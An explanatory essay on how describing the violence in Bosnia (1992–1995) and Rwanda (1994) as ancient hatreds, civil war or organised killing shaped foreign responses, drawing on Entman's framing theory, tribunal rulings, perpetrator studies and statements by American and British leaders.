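# Describing mass violence as civil war or ancient hatreds, and what the description does to the response

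## What a frame is and how it can point to a response

During the war in Bosnia (1992–1995) and the genocide in Rwanda (1994), many officials and journalists abroad described the killing as an old feud between peoples, or as a civil war in which both sides shared the guilt. Critics have since said that these descriptions hid campaigns run by identifiable leaders and made doing little look prudent. Others reply that governments stayed out for their own reasons and would have found another way to justify it. The same dispute can arise over other warnings, such as the warning that AI progress is accelerating, which sceptics describe as hype or ordinary commercial competition.

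### One massacre, two descriptions

On 13 April 1994, a week after Rwanda's president died in a rocket attack on his plane, men with guns, grenades and machetes killed the people sheltering in the church at Musha, about 40 km east of the capital, Kigali. The victims belonged to the country's Tutsi minority. Reuters, in *Hutus kill 1,180 Tutsis in Rwandan church paper* (1994), reported a priest's count of 1,180 dead. Kwibuka's *14 April 1994*, a page from Rwanda's commemoration of the genocide, gives 5,000.

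Christianity Today, an American evangelical magazine, covered the massacre at Musha under the heading "Tribal Conflicts", in an article about "renewed intertribal violence". Its sentence on the massacre states that more than 1,000 Tutsi died but does not mention who killed them.

Eleven years later, the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), which the United Nations set up to try those responsible, found that Laurent Semanza had ordered the massacre. Semanza was a former mayor who led the greater Kigali branch of the president's party. The tribunal's appeals judges raised his sentence from 25 to 35 years because ordering the killing was graver than aiding and abetting it, for which the trial judges had convicted him (ICTR, 2005). A survivor had testified that Semanza arrived with party militiamen and that the attackers separated Hutu children from Tutsi children before they opened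 fire.

It would be unfair to call the article a lie, because a reporter in 1994 could not know what a court would establish after years of testimony. The magazine reported that soldiers of the Presidential Guard were blamed for much of the killing in Kigali, and it quoted a missionary who said that the killers going from house to house "seemed to know where to look". The article therefore included signs that the killing was organised, but its heading and general nouns presented the killings as episodes in a quarrel between tribes.

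### Entman's four functions

Communication scholars call this kind of selection a frame. In the usual definition, from Entman's *Framing* (1993), to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more ...", meaning easier to notice, understand or remember. The selection promotes a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement, a remedy, or some combination of these.

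Entman's own example is American news coverage of foreign affairs during the cold war. In this coverage, the problem was a civil war somewhere, the cause was communist rebels, the judgement was that they were godless aggressors, and the remedy was American support for the other side. A reader who accepted the first three was already close to accepting the fourth. A frame need not contain all four, though, and a single phrase can convey several. "Tribal violence" defines a problem and suggests a cause, but leaves the reader to decide who is to blame and what should be done.

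Entman shows how much wording can matter by citing an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this version, 72 percent chose the certain option. Kahneman and Tversky then described the same programmes by the number of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the certain option in this version.

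In this experiment, "200 saved" and "400 dead" are both true of the same programme, but descriptions of a massacre such as "tribal warfare" and "a massacre that a party official ordered" differ about who did what. One can be right and the other wrong, or each can be right about part of the violence. Someone who reacts differently to the two may simply be reacting to different information.

Much of a frame's effect also comes from what it leaves out. Entman observes that before the Gulf War of 1991, American political leaders argued over whether to fight Iraq at once or try sanctions first, and news coverage followed them. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait hardly came up, so few people had occasion to support it. Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, a point some later scholars have been slow to heed. Readers bring their own beliefs and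 may ignore what the text emphasizes.

### The two wars in outline

Bosnia and Herzegovina was one of Yugoslavia's six republics. In the 1991 census, 43.5 percent of its people described themselves as Muslims (the group now usually called Bosniaks), 31.2 percent as Serbs and 17.4 percent as Croats. The usual starting date for the war is 6 April 1992, when the European Community recognised Bosnia's independence. The war ended on 21 November 1995 with a peace agreement at Dayton, Ohio.

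Three sides fought in the Bosnian war. The government's army was mainly Bosniak. Bosnian Serb forces, backed by Serbia, took most of the country in the first months and besieged the capital, Sarajevo. Bosnian Croat forces, backed by Croatia, began the war as the government's allies, fought against the government in 1993 and allied with it again in 1994. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb troops captured Srebrenica, an eastern town that the United Nations had declared a safe area, and killed about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys.

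About 100,000 people died in the war, most of them Bosniaks. Older books and articles often give a figure of 200,000 or more, which goes back to wartime estimates by Bosnian officials. The officials had to combine reported deaths with missing people and could not check one list against another. After the war, the Research and Documentation Center in Sarajevo and demographers at the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal worked from records of individual victims. They matched names across sources and removed duplicates, and the total fell by about half.

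Rwanda, in central Africa, had a Hutu majority and a Tutsi minority that reports in 1994 put at 10 to 15 percent of the population. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up largely of Tutsi exiles and their children, invaded and began a civil war. A peace accord signed at Arusha, Tanzania, in August 1993 promised a shared government, and a UN force of about 2,500 soldiers came to monitor it. On 6 April 1994 a rocket brought down the plane of President Juvénal Habyarimana, a Hutu. Within hours the Presidential Guard was killing opposition politicians in Kigali. Soldiers and party militias slaughtered Tutsi across the country, while the army and the RPF went back to war. The killing lasted about a hundred days, until the RPF controlled most of Rwanda.

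Rwanda's death toll is less certain than Bosnia's. PBS (2008) gives more than 500,000, close to the lowest estimates in common use. A UN inquiry in 1999 used about 800,000, and the Rwandan government counts more than a million. The range is wide partly because nobody knows exactly how many Tutsi lived in Rwanda before April 1994 or how many survived, and partly because only some totals include Hutu victims.

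### Three accounts and the response each suggests

In June 1994, the Los Angeles Times article *9 Priests Among 72 Slain in New Rwanda Massacre* reported that up to 500,000 people had died since the "civil war erupted anew", in a conflict involving "historic animosities" between Hutu and Tutsi. Fourteen years later, PBS attributed a similar number of deaths to a slaughter organised by the Hutu government. Together, the two reports contain the three accounts that recur in arguments about both countries: civil war, ancient hatreds and slaughter organised by a government. Entman's functions show where these accounts differ.

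| Account | Problem | Cause | Blame | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient hatreds | A feud between peoples has flared up again | Old, mutual hostility that outsiders cannot change | Nobody in particular, or everybody | Stay out, or keep the groups apart |
| Two-sided civil war | Internal parties are fighting for power or territory | A political dispute, or a settlement that failed | Both parties | A ceasefire, mediation, neutral peacekeepers |
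| Organised killing | Armed men are attacking civilians of one group | A policy that identifiable leaders direct | Those leaders and the people who carry out the policy | Protect the victims and coerce the perpetrators |

The ancient-hatreds account leaves outsiders the least to do. If the hostility is centuries old and mutual, diplomacy will not end it, and anyone who intervenes risks being trapped in it indefinitely. Allan Little, who covered Bosnia for the BBC, later recalled the consensus he had met there: "It was nobody's fault. It was just, somehow, the nature of the region." He called this a lie that suited Western governments. At most, the account supports physically separating the groups, with a line of troops or by partition. People who were there did not always accept this account. Clayton (1994), in *Rwanda priest recounts atrocities*, wrote of "an orgy of bloodletting", but the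 priest he interviewed, who had survived another church massacre, insisted that local people had lived together for years without trouble and that politicians had incited them.

A civil war, by contrast, has parties with aims and commanders who can sign agreements, so a mediator can try to broker a settlement. In *When Frames Collide*, the media scholar Philip Hammond groups this account with ancient hatreds as a single "ethnic war" frame, and journalists often combined the two, as The Christian Science Monitor did in *Rwanda Engulfed in Week Of Ethnic Warfare*. They are still worth separating because they have different implications for whether talks can help. Neither account identifies an aggressor. Peacekeepers who take the civil-war view stay impartial, since a force that favours one party loses the other's consent and with it the ceasefire.

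On the organised-killing account, that impartiality is a serious mistake. A ceasefire between two armies does little for a family in a church many miles from the front, and negotiating it may mean treating the people who direct the massacres as partners in peace. The account therefore points towards sending troops who may use force to protect civilians, and putting pressure on the leaders through sanctions, arrest or bombing. It can also make some victims easier to overlook. Hammond shows that in 1995 several British journalists avoided the term "ethnic cleansing", the forced removal of a group from a territory, when Croatian forces drove out well over 100,000 Serbs. Readers already knew the Serbs as the perpetrators, so it was hard to present them as victims.

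A single news report can contain all three accounts. The Reuters story of 8 April, *Fighting rages in Rwandan capital* (1994), opened with "rival tribes and political groups" fighting for control "in renewed civil war". Further down, residents described soldiers searching house to house for Tutsi and their Hutu political allies. The last line described hatred between Hutu and Tutsi as older than independence in 1962. There was a battle in Kigali that day, and the reporter had very little time to make sense of it. But a hurried reader would have taken in mainly the civil war and the rival tribes. Entman's general point is that scattering contrary facts through a story does not give readers a second interpretation with equal prominence. The remedy in the story also matched its opening, since the UN mission appealed to Rwandans to end the violence and asked the countries behind the Arusha accord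 to help restore order.

Each account makes some responses look sensible and others odd, but it doesn't logically require any of them, and other considerations can outweigh it. A government can accept that leaders are organising a massacre and still decide that too many of its soldiers would die stopping it. Another can firmly believe that ancient hatreds are behind the violence and yet send a large army to stand between the groups.

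### Where the word genocide fits

Genocide is a legal term that only partly overlaps with the organised-killing account. The Genocide Convention of 1948 lists five kinds of act: killing members of a group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing conditions of life meant to destroy the group physically, preventing births within it, and forcibly transferring its children. Any of these is genocide if the person who commits it intends to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such.

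Intent is therefore the hard part to prove. Judges may infer it from the scale of the killing and the systematic choice of victims, and the judges who heard Semanza's appeal held that prosecutors need not prove a high-level plan. The list of protected groups leaves out political groups, so leaders who organise the murder of their political opponents commit grave crimes, but those killings alone are not genocide. This matters in Rwanda, where the killers also hunted Hutu who opposed the government. No treaty makes ethnic cleansing a separate crime, and whether a given case is also genocide again depends on intent. Under the definition, genocide can occur during a civil war.

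States that join the Genocide Convention undertake to prevent and punish genocide. Some writers conclude that calling the violence in Bosnia genocide would have obliged governments to act. Gregory Kent, whose study of British coverage Hammond criticises, argues that recognising genocide there would have created clear legal duties. But the Convention does not spell out what prevention requires, and it does not automatically commit states to sending troops.

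### Four questions that are easy to run together

The charge that bad descriptions helped let the killing continue raises four questions. Was the description accurate? Who used it, and what did they know at the time? Did they believe it, or use it as an excuse? Did it change what governments did?

An accurate description can still be insincere. A diplomat who said in April 1994 that Rwanda was in a civil war was telling the truth, but could have said it to avoid talking about the massacres. A mistaken description does not prove bad faith either, since, as Entman notes, people frame things unconsciously as well as deliberately. Officials who were sent a warning did not necessarily know of the danger or believe in it, because they may not have read the warning, or may have read it and thought it exaggerated.

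The effect on policy is the hardest to establish, and it is independent of all the rest. A president who sincerely believed in ancient hatreds might have stayed out even without that belief, because voters would not accept casualties. An excuse that nobody in the cabinet believed might still have done damage by calming the public or giving allied governments something to repeat. Near Musha, two priests and a Spanish reporter asked Italian soldiers to help the wounded. According to Reuters' account of the massacre, the soldiers answered that their assignment was to rescue three priests. They were close enough to see for themselves, and a different description of the violence would probably not have changed their orders that afternoon.

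The policy people want can also shape how they describe the violence. Hammond doubts that news frames cause foreign policy at all. He thinks it more likely that people first want an intervention, then campaign for the word that would justify it. Showing that a government used a certain description and did little is therefore not enough to establish that the description had an effect. It also matters whether the description came before the decision and whether officials used the same language in private as in public. The strongest evidence comes from cases in which the description changed while the expense and risks of acting stayed roughly the same.

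## How far the violence in Bosnia and Rwanda was organised, and how far it was war

Investigators and judges have since gathered far more evidence about Bosnia and Rwanda than any reporter had at the time. Most of it supports the view that the killing was organised. It also confirms that both countries were at war, and that some of the killers acted on fears and memories that politicians exploited but did not invent.

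### How ethnic cleansing worked in one Bosnian district

In October 1992 the UN Security Council asked for a Commission of Experts to examine reports of war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The five-member commission had little money, and DePaul University in Chicago, rather than the UN, paid more than $1 million for its database. By April 1994 the commission had received over 65,000 pages of documents and carried out 32 missions. It could not verify everything, so it studied a few places closely.

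One was Prijedor, a district in north-western Bosnia. At the 1991 census it had 112,470 people, 44 percent of them Muslims and 42.5 percent Serbs. The Commission's final report, which the Secretary-General sent to the Security Council with his *Letter Dated 24 May 1994*, reconstructs events there from 300 to 400 statements by survivors and the local Serb media.

Serb politicians in Prijedor began building their own administration and police more than six months before they took power. Early in 1992 a small armed group seized the television transmitter on Mount Kozara, and the district began receiving programmes from Belgrade instead of Sarajevo. On the night of 29–30 April, Serb police took over in half an hour without firing a shot. A local Serb newspaper later praised their organiser, Simo Drljača, reporting that after "half a year of illegal work" he had 1,775 armed people waiting in 13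 police stations.

The new authorities dismissed most non-Serbs from their jobs and collected their weapons. In late May, after a few Serb soldiers died in a shooting near the village of Hambarine, Serb artillery shelled the village for several hours and infantry searched every home. The next day Serb forces attacked the Kozarac area, where almost 27,000 people lived. They took the men they captured to camps at Omarska and Keraterm, where guards tortured and killed prisoners. Politicians, judges, clergy, academics and business people seem to have been the main targets. Most of the women passed through a third camp, Trnopolje, before trucks, buses and cattle wagons carried them out of the district. People who left had to sign over their property and accept that they would never return. Between the census and June 1993, the number of Muslims in Prijedor fell from 49,454 to 6,124.

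On 30 May fewer than 150 armed non-Serbs tried and failed to retake Prijedor town. Serb forces controlled the surrounding districts and most of the roads, and the Commission concluded that the non-Serbs posed no real threat. But a journalist who had arrived that morning could truthfully have reported a battle between two sides.

The Commission received evidence of the same pattern in Banja Luka, Brčko, Foča and Zvornik, which lay in an arc linking Serbia with the Serb-inhabited parts of Bosnia and Croatia. In some of these places the Serb residents slipped away before the attack began. Committees of local politicians and police supervised the expulsions, with support from the Bosnian Serb army. The Commission inferred that ethnic cleansing was "a purposeful policy", with some planning and coordination from above. The inference is strong, though it rests more on the pattern of events than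 on written orders. Tadeusz Mazowiecki, the United Nations special rapporteur on human rights in the former Yugoslavia, had pointed out in 1993 that Serb forces went on persecuting Muslims and Croats after taking military control of an area, which combat can't explain.

Other forces committed similar crimes. Bosnian Croats, with support from Croatia, drove Muslims out of parts of Herzegovina, and Croatian forces burned Serb villages and killed civilians in Croatia. Bosnian government troops also committed grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, though the Commission had fewer reports of these and did not find a policy of ethnic cleansing behind them. The Commission rejected any "moral equivalence" between the parties but admitted that it could not count each side's violations, so the rejection depends mainly on the evidence of policy and does not imply that Serb civilians were safe.

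### What the courts decided about Belgrade and genocide

If Serbia was running the Bosnian Serb war effort, "civil war" leaves out one of the main participants. The Yugoslav army officially withdrew from Bosnia in the spring of 1992 but left behind its Bosnian Serb soldiers and their equipment. The UN's Yugoslavia tribunal in The Hague later convicted Duško Tadić, a Serb politician from Kozarac, of crimes in the Prijedor district. In 1999 the appeals judges in his case held that Belgrade still had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb army after the withdrawal, because it paid and equipped the army and helped plan and direct its operations. They concluded that the conflict was international under the law of war.

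The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, applied a stricter test when it decided Bosnia's case against Serbia in February 2007. To hold Serbia responsible for the Srebrenica massacre, it required proof that the Bosnian Serbs had depended completely on Serbia, or that Serbia had directed or effectively controlled the massacre itself. It found neither, but it did find that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide, because Serbia had great influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders, should have known of the serious risk and did nothing. The court said the duty requires states to use whatever means are reasonably available to them, so states with more influence have to do more.

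The two rulings are compatible, because a government can sustain another army's war without ordering a particular massacre. Slobodan Milošević, Serbia's president during the war, died in 2006 before the tribunal reached a verdict. But in 2023, appeals judges at the tribunal's successor court held two senior officials of his state security service, Jovica Stanišić and Franko Simatović, responsible as participants in a joint plan to remove non-Serbs by force from large parts of Croatia and Bosnia.

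The International Court of Justice accepted that Serb forces had killed and abused Bosniaks in great numbers across the country, but it found genocide only at Srebrenica, where the evidence convinced it that the perpetrators meant to destroy the group in part. The judges thought the killings elsewhere might have been a means of driving people away. The Hague tribunal likewise convicted the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić and his army commander, Ratko Mladić, of genocide at Srebrenica but not in the expulsions of 1992. The Commission had headed its study of Prijedor "alleged genocide", but the tribunal acquitted the district's wartime mayor, Milomir Stakić, of genocide and convicted him of extermination and persecution.

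Some lawyers think this reading of intent is too narrow. Awn Al-Khasawneh, the court's vice-president, dissented partly because he thought the overall pattern of atrocities could show intent. As the rulings stand, the courts' later findings support describing the campaign of 1992 as organised killing and expulsion, but not as genocide.

### How the killing in Rwanda was organised

Rwanda's killers had the backing of the state. The Presidential Guard had between 700 and 1,500 men and the army about 50,000, according to the political scientist John Mueller's *The Banality of "Ethnic War"* (2000). About 1,700 members of the Interahamwe, the ruling party's militia, had training and uniforms, and tens of thousands of people may have joined them after the killing began. Soldiers and militiamen usually led the attacks on churches and schools where Tutsi had gathered. Prefects, mayors and local councillors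 called men out for patrols and roadblocks, where guards looked for Tutsi by checking the ethnicity recorded on identity cards. Radio RTLM, a private station close to the president's circle, named targets and praised the killers. According to Human Rights Watch's *Acknowledging Genocide* (1999), in late April the station was urging listeners to finish "cleaning up" Kigali before 5 May, the day planned for President Habyarimana's funeral.

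In the southern prefecture of Butare, what the authorities did explains the timing of the massacres better than old hatred does. The prefect, the only Tutsi to hold such a post, kept most of the area calm for almost two weeks. The interim government, which had taken office after Habyarimana's death, then removed him. On 19 April the interim president gave a speech in Butare scolding people for standing aside, and large massacres began almost at once.

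Rwanda was also at war. The RPF fought government troops for control of Kigali until early July, and its soldiers also killed civilians, probably tens of thousands during 1994. But most Tutsi victims died in places that the government held, often far from any fighting. Human Rights Watch reports that the interim government refused to end the killings until the RPF stopped fighting. By setting this condition, the government implied that it controlled the killings.

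How long the leaders had been planning is much less certain. Mueller writes, following many early accounts, that Hutu extremists had planned the basic elements for years. In December 2008 the Rwanda tribunal convicted Colonel Théoneste Bagosora of genocide and crimes against humanity. He was the most senior official in the defence ministry in the first days of the genocide and, to many, its chief architect. But the judges acquitted him and his co-accused of conspiring before 6 April 1994 to commit genocide.

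The prosecutors had shown that officers armed and trained militias and drew up lists of suspected opponents. The judges agreed that these steps were consistent with a plan for genocide. But the steps were also consistent with preparing for renewed war against the RPF, and a criminal conviction requires that guilt be the only reasonable inference. The judges expressly left open whether other evidence might later prove an earlier plan.

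The acquittal does not mean that the killing was spontaneous. Jean Kambanda, the interim prime minister, had pleaded guilty in 1998 to genocide and to conspiring with other leaders while in office. The leaders could have built up the militias mainly for war and a power struggle, then decided on extermination in the hours and days after the president's death. In that case, a foreign official who failed to foresee genocide in March would have a better excuse than one who failed to recognise it in late April.

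### What 210 perpetrators said

In 2002 the political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators in prisons across Rwanda, most of them selected at random, and published the results in *The Order of Genocide* (2006). Most of the men recalled good relations with their Tutsi neighbours before April 1994, and many had Tutsi relatives. They said they took part mainly because they were afraid or were pressured. They had heard that the RPF had murdered the president and was coming to kill Hutu. Officials, soldiers or other villagers had come to the door and told them to join, and refusing could mean a fine, a beating or death. Some wanted loot, but few gave hatred of Tutsi, or the radio, as their main reason.

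These answers can't be taken at face value. A man who has confessed to murder has good reason to say that somebody forced him, and a prisoner of an RPF-led government might well hide his hatred of Tutsi. Straus tried to limit the problem by interviewing people who had already been sentenced and so had less to gain by lying. His sample did not include the national leaders, who may have had quite different motives. Still, the answers fit what happened in Butare, where participation spread after the authorities began to support the killing.

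Ethnicity still matters in Straus's explanation. Pressure on men to take part worked because enough of them accepted, at least for the moment, that every Tutsi belonged to the enemy. The war made this idea plausible, and officials ordered men to act on it. His explanation therefore draws on all three accounts, though it leaves little room for centuries-old hatred.

### Small armed bands or whole peoples

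Mueller goes further and argues that "ethnic war", meaning one whole people fighting another, essentially does not exist. On his account, politicians recruited criminals, football hooligans and drifters, who terrorised everyone else. The Yugoslav army had to rely on such people because ordinary conscripts would not fight. Only half of Serbia's reservists obeyed the call-up, and in Belgrade only 15 percent did. In a 1990 poll across Yugoslavia, 61 percent of respondents completely rejected the idea that each of its nations should have its own state. In Višegrad, a town in eastern Bosnia, a local man, Milan Lukić, and about fifteen companions drove out 14,500 Muslims.

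If Mueller is right, outsiders could have done much more than they believed, because a disciplined army would only have had to protect a large population from a small number of attackers. He points out that Croatia's rebuilt army took one Serb-held area in 32 hours in May 1995, and that a weak UN force saved several thousand people in a Kigali stadium just by refusing to let the killers in.

Mueller argues convincingly that neighbours did not spontaneously turn on each other, but he is less convincing on who was in charge. Fifteen men could terrorise Višegrad because the Yugoslav army had captured the town first. The attack on Kozarac began with artillery and tanks, and the regular Bosnian Serb army carried out the massacre at Srebrenica, which Mueller treats as a partial exception to his account. Rwanda also had an army that could fight. Mueller concedes that the RPF had to battle for Kigali,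 so an outside force might have found policing the country harder than he suggests.

Mueller estimates that Rwanda had a core of 50,000 killers, about 2 percent of Hutu males over the age of thirteen. If each had killed one person a week for a hundred days, more than 700,000 people would have died. This shows only that a group that small could have committed the genocide. Mueller allows that as many as 200,000 people may have participated, which he puts at less than 9 percent of the same population. Straus estimates 175,000 to 210,000 participants, or 14 to 17 percent of adult Hutu men. The totals are close, and the percentages differ mainly because Mueller includes teenage boys and old men in the population. If Straus is right, far too many men took part for the killing to have been the work of a few gangs, though most adult Hutu men did not join.

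Anna Simons, in an exchange with Mueller (2001) in *International Security*, objects that he neglects earlier killings in both countries and so cannot explain why his "thugs" attacked some groups and spared others. Mueller's answer is that ethnicity was only the line along which the gangs happened to form, and that loyalty to a football team might have served as well. This seems to me—

though the point is arguable—too quick. No Rwandan identity card recorded which team its holder supported, and supporters of a rival club had not massacred anybody's grandparents.

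In *Possible and Impossible Solutions to Ethnic Civil Wars* (1996), the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann argues that war itself hardens identities. A Bosnian who had thought of himself as a Yugoslav could no longer do so once armed men were sorting people by their names. Even if he hated nobody, he needed his own group's protection. Where groups live intermingled, each group's efforts to protect itself look like a threat to the other, and whoever attacks first gains an advantage. Kaufmann concludes that after serious violence the groups will be safe only when they live in separate, defensible areas, and that outsiders should help people move safely instead of trying to rebuild mixed communities.

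Kaufmann's argument does not depend on ancient hatreds. His conclusion might still follow if a few gangs started the war, as Mueller believes. James Fearon and David Laitin describe a similar process in *Violence and the Social Construction of Ethnic Identity* (2000), a review of expert accounts of several very violent conflicts. In the most common account, leaders provoke violence to gain or keep power, and the violence then makes the groups more hostile.

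Kaufmann's remedy, separating the groups, is harder to defend than his diagnosis. Separation can complete the expulsions that the perpetrators began, and a statistical study by Nicholas Sambanis in 2000 found little evidence that partition prevents wars from starting again. Rwanda shows that large-scale killing can stop without separation, since Hutu and Tutsi still live among each other. But they do so under an authoritarian government after one side's military victory, so the case hardly proves that reconciliation is easy.

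### A civil war that was also a campaign against civilians

*Bosnia's Civil War*, a chapter by Stathis Kalyvas and Nicholas Sambanis in the World Bank's *Understanding Civil War* (2005), treats the war in Bosnia as a civil war and examines whether general theories of civil war can explain it. It uses a statistical model by the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, which estimates the risk of war from factors such as income, economic growth, population and the time since the last war.

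Without Bosnia in its data, the model gives the country a 5 percent chance of a civil war starting in 1990–94, below the average of 7 percent for all the cases. With Bosnia included, the figure rises to 8 percent. Much of the risk comes from the war in Croatia the year before, which Kalyvas and Sambanis count as a recent war for Bosnia too. If Bosnia had been an independent state at peace since 1960, its estimated risk would have been 5.4 times lower. These estimates cannot prove what caused the war, but they point to a weakness in the ancient-hatreds account, since a hostility that had lasted for centuries would not explain why war came in 1992. The break-up of Yugoslavia, the war in Croatia and an army that was handing out weapons do explain the timing.

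They also show how politics can change the meaning of ethnic diversity. A standard index gives the chance, in percent, that two people picked at random belong to different groups:

index = 100 × (1 − the sum of the squares of each group's share)

The index for Bosnia's main groups is 67. But if Serbs, at 31.5 percent, see everyone else as a single hostile bloc, it falls to 100 × (1 − 0.315² − 0.685²), or about 43. The same calculation for Muslims gives about 49. With only two groups, the index peaks at 50, when they are equal in size. So people who expected the other groups to unite against them saw a country of several minorities as one split nearly in half.

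Pre-war Bosnia was less harmonious than some opponents of the ancient-hatreds account describe. The intermarriage rate was 11.9 percent in 1989 and had not been rising, and all three main groups had remained fairly closed. In Kalyvas and Sambanis's view, Serbs had some grounds to fear that an independent Bosnia would reduce their rights. That fear helps explain why some supported a separate Serb state, but it does not justify the camps at Omarska and Keraterm.

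The tribunal's ruling in the Tadić case does not make the label "civil war" wrong either. Lawyers ask whether a foreign state controls one of the armies because the answer decides which rules apply. Political scientists usually define a civil war as a fight between organised parties within a country for control of it, and many civil wars have foreign sponsors. Most of the soldiers in Bosnia were Bosnians, and they fought over Bosnian territory. The war between Rwanda's government and the RPF also fits this definition.

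A civil war can be the setting for genocide or ethnic cleansing and make either easier to carry out. The Rwandan authorities used the war as a reason to call every Tutsi an accomplice of the RPF, and the war in Bosnia gave Serb leaders an army. The civil-war account becomes misleading when people take it to mean that the dead were casualties of the fighting, or that a ceasefire would save those still alive. A ceasefire in April 1994 that left the interim government in control of most of Rwanda would have kept most of the surviving Tutsi under its rule. People who described Bosnia's war as a civil war were right that it could end in a negotiated settlement, but the parties signed the Dayton agreement only after NATO bombing and Croat and Bosniak offensives had weakened the Bosnian Serbs.

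The weakest part of the ancient-hatreds account is its claim that the hatreds are ancient. In Rwanda, Hutu and Tutsi were distinct groups before colonial rule, but Belgian officials fixed the division by recording it on identity cards in the 1930s, and the first large-scale killings of Tutsi as a group came with the revolution that began in 1959. Marie Berry notes in *Violence and the Transformation of Ethno-Racial Categories in Rwanda* that researchers now attribute the violence to competition over political power instead of tribal tension.

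The bitter memories in Bosnia dated from the Second World War, not from ancient times. The Ustasha, the Croatian fascists who governed Bosnia under German protection, murdered Serbs in huge numbers, and some Muslims served in their forces. In the summer of 1942 German and Ustasha troops swept through Mount Kozara, above Prijedor, and sent tens of thousands of Serb civilians to camps. A Serb who was ten that summer was sixty in 1992. When Prijedor's radio station and newspaper claimed that year that Muslim extremists were preparing genocide against the Serbs, many of their audience had relatives who had died in the wartime genocide.

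## How the American and British governments described Bosnia

American and British leaders did not have the courts' findings, but they knew early on who was doing most of the killing. In April 1992, the first month of the war, the State Department publicly blamed Serb forces and the Yugoslav army. In May the European Community, to which Britain belonged, put by far the greatest share of the blame on that army and on Belgrade. Neither government withdrew the charge, but over the next three years their leaders also said that the hatreds were centuries old, that the conflict was a civil war, or that every side was guilty.

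### Blame and old hatreds in the same speech

On 6 August 1992 American viewers saw the first pictures of prison camps run by Bosnian Serbs, which The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour broadcast that evening. The same day President George H. W. Bush told reporters at an air base in Colorado that "aggressors and extremists" were pursuing "a vile policy" of ethnic cleansing. A moment later he described a "convoluted conflict that grows out of age-old animosities", in which the lines between friends and enemies were jumbled and no outside force could impose a lasting settlement (*Remarks on the Situation in Bosnia and an Exchange With Reporters*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1992).

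The measures Bush announced fitted both descriptions. Tighter sanctions on Serbia and full diplomatic relations with Bosnia made sense if one state was attacking another. He also asked the UN to authorise force, but only to get food and medicine through, and the Security Council agreed a week later. When a reporter asked whether the footage of shelled civilians made him want to bomb the guns, Bush called it "a very complicated military question" and didn't mention feuds.

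Other members of his administration were also inconsistent. In July 1992 the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, called the war "an internal civil war" while his government was demanding that Serbia stop its "aggression". The Christian Science Monitor's *The Balkan Catastrophe* pointed out the contradiction at the time. Lawrence Eagleburger, a former ambassador to Belgrade who became acting secretary of state in August, told a conference in London that Serbs were the "most guilty today" (Los Angeles Times, 1992). In September he promised to "bleed the Serbian economy until they cry uncle", in an interview with the Los Angeles Times (1992), but he also said that month that outsiders could do nothing until the Bosnians, Serbs and Croats decided to stop killing each other.

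Eagleburger wanted to leave the matter to the Yugoslavs even before the war in Bosnia began. In a November 1991 interview for Job (1991), *Killing Must Stop*, he said that Yugoslavs, not foreigners, should shape the country's future and that Washington would support whatever they negotiated. The talk of Bosnians, Serbs and Croats killing each other came later and supported a position he already held.

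### John Major's answer about Germany

John Major, Britain's prime minister, also gave both accounts on the same day, 31 December 1992. Asked what Europe could do, he began with "age-old feuds and hatreds" that break out "from time to time". When pressed about Serb aggression, he said that everyone was to blame to some extent but that "the primary blame, beyond a doubt in our mind" lay with the Serbs. Both answers are in the John Major Archive's *Mr Major's Comments on the Balkans* (1992).

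John Major made his best-known remark on the subject in the House of Commons on 23 June 1993, when a Conservative MP, Iain Duncan Smith, asked whether Germany's rush to recognise Croatia and Bosnia had brought on the war (Hansard, 1993). Major answered that the biggest single cause was the collapse of the Soviet Union and of the discipline it had "exerted over ancient hatreds in the old Yugoslavia". This is poor history, because Yugoslavia broke with Moscow in 1948 and the Soviet Union had not disciplined it since. Fear of a Soviet invasion may have helped to hold the country together, but that is a different claim from Major's. His answer did let him avoid an awkward question, since Britain had recognised the new states too.

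Earlier in the same session, Major had explained why Britain was not fighting. Paddy Ashdown, the Liberal Democrat leader, said Europe's politicians had let the Serbs understand that nobody would stop them. In a reply that did not mention ancient hatreds, Major said the only choices had ever been to send "literally hundreds of thousands of western troops", which he said no government would do, or to deliver aid and seek a settlement. He wondered whether Ashdown would have supported him once the dead and injured came home.

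Critics in Parliament thought ministers used such descriptions to justify staying out of the war. In a debate on 26 July 1993 (Hansard, 1993), one MP complained that ministers looking for an excuse often said Britain could not get involved in a civil war. Major's June answers suggest that the complaint was only partly right, because he gave a misleading account of the war but was quite open about the military reason for staying out.

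### The arms embargo

The Security Council banned arms sales to the whole of Yugoslavia in September 1991. Once Bosnia was at war, the ban hurt the Bosnian government most, because the Bosnian Serbs already had the Yugoslav army's weapons. In *U.S. Policy Toward the Former Yugoslavia*, which criticizes Washington on nearly every point, Meyer (2002) writes that the embargo cemented the Serbs' near-monopoly on weapons.

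Defenders of the arms embargo talked about the quantity of weapons and said little about who held them. Bush said of the area, "I think it needs less arms", according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). In the John Major Archive's *Mr Major's Doorstep Interview in Copenhagen* (1993), Major says he wanted to "stop the killing, not add to the killing". That argument is reasonable if the two sides are equally armed and equally guilty, but much weaker if one side is driving the other out of its homes with artillery that the other side lacks.

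A better argument for the embargo did not depend on who was guilty. Daalder (2016), in *The Problem from Hell*, a history of President Clinton's Bosnia policy, notes that lifting the ban might have provoked a massive Serb offensive before the Bosnian government's new weapons arrived. In January 1995 Warren Christopher, Clinton's secretary of state, told a House committee that the embargo was unfair, but that if America broke it alone, the UN troops would leave and Sarajevo would be exposed. The Croatian news agency Hina reported him as saying that breaking it alone would also "Americanize" the war. John Smith, Britain's opposition Labour leader, pressed Major to consider limited air strikes but agreed with him about the embargo.

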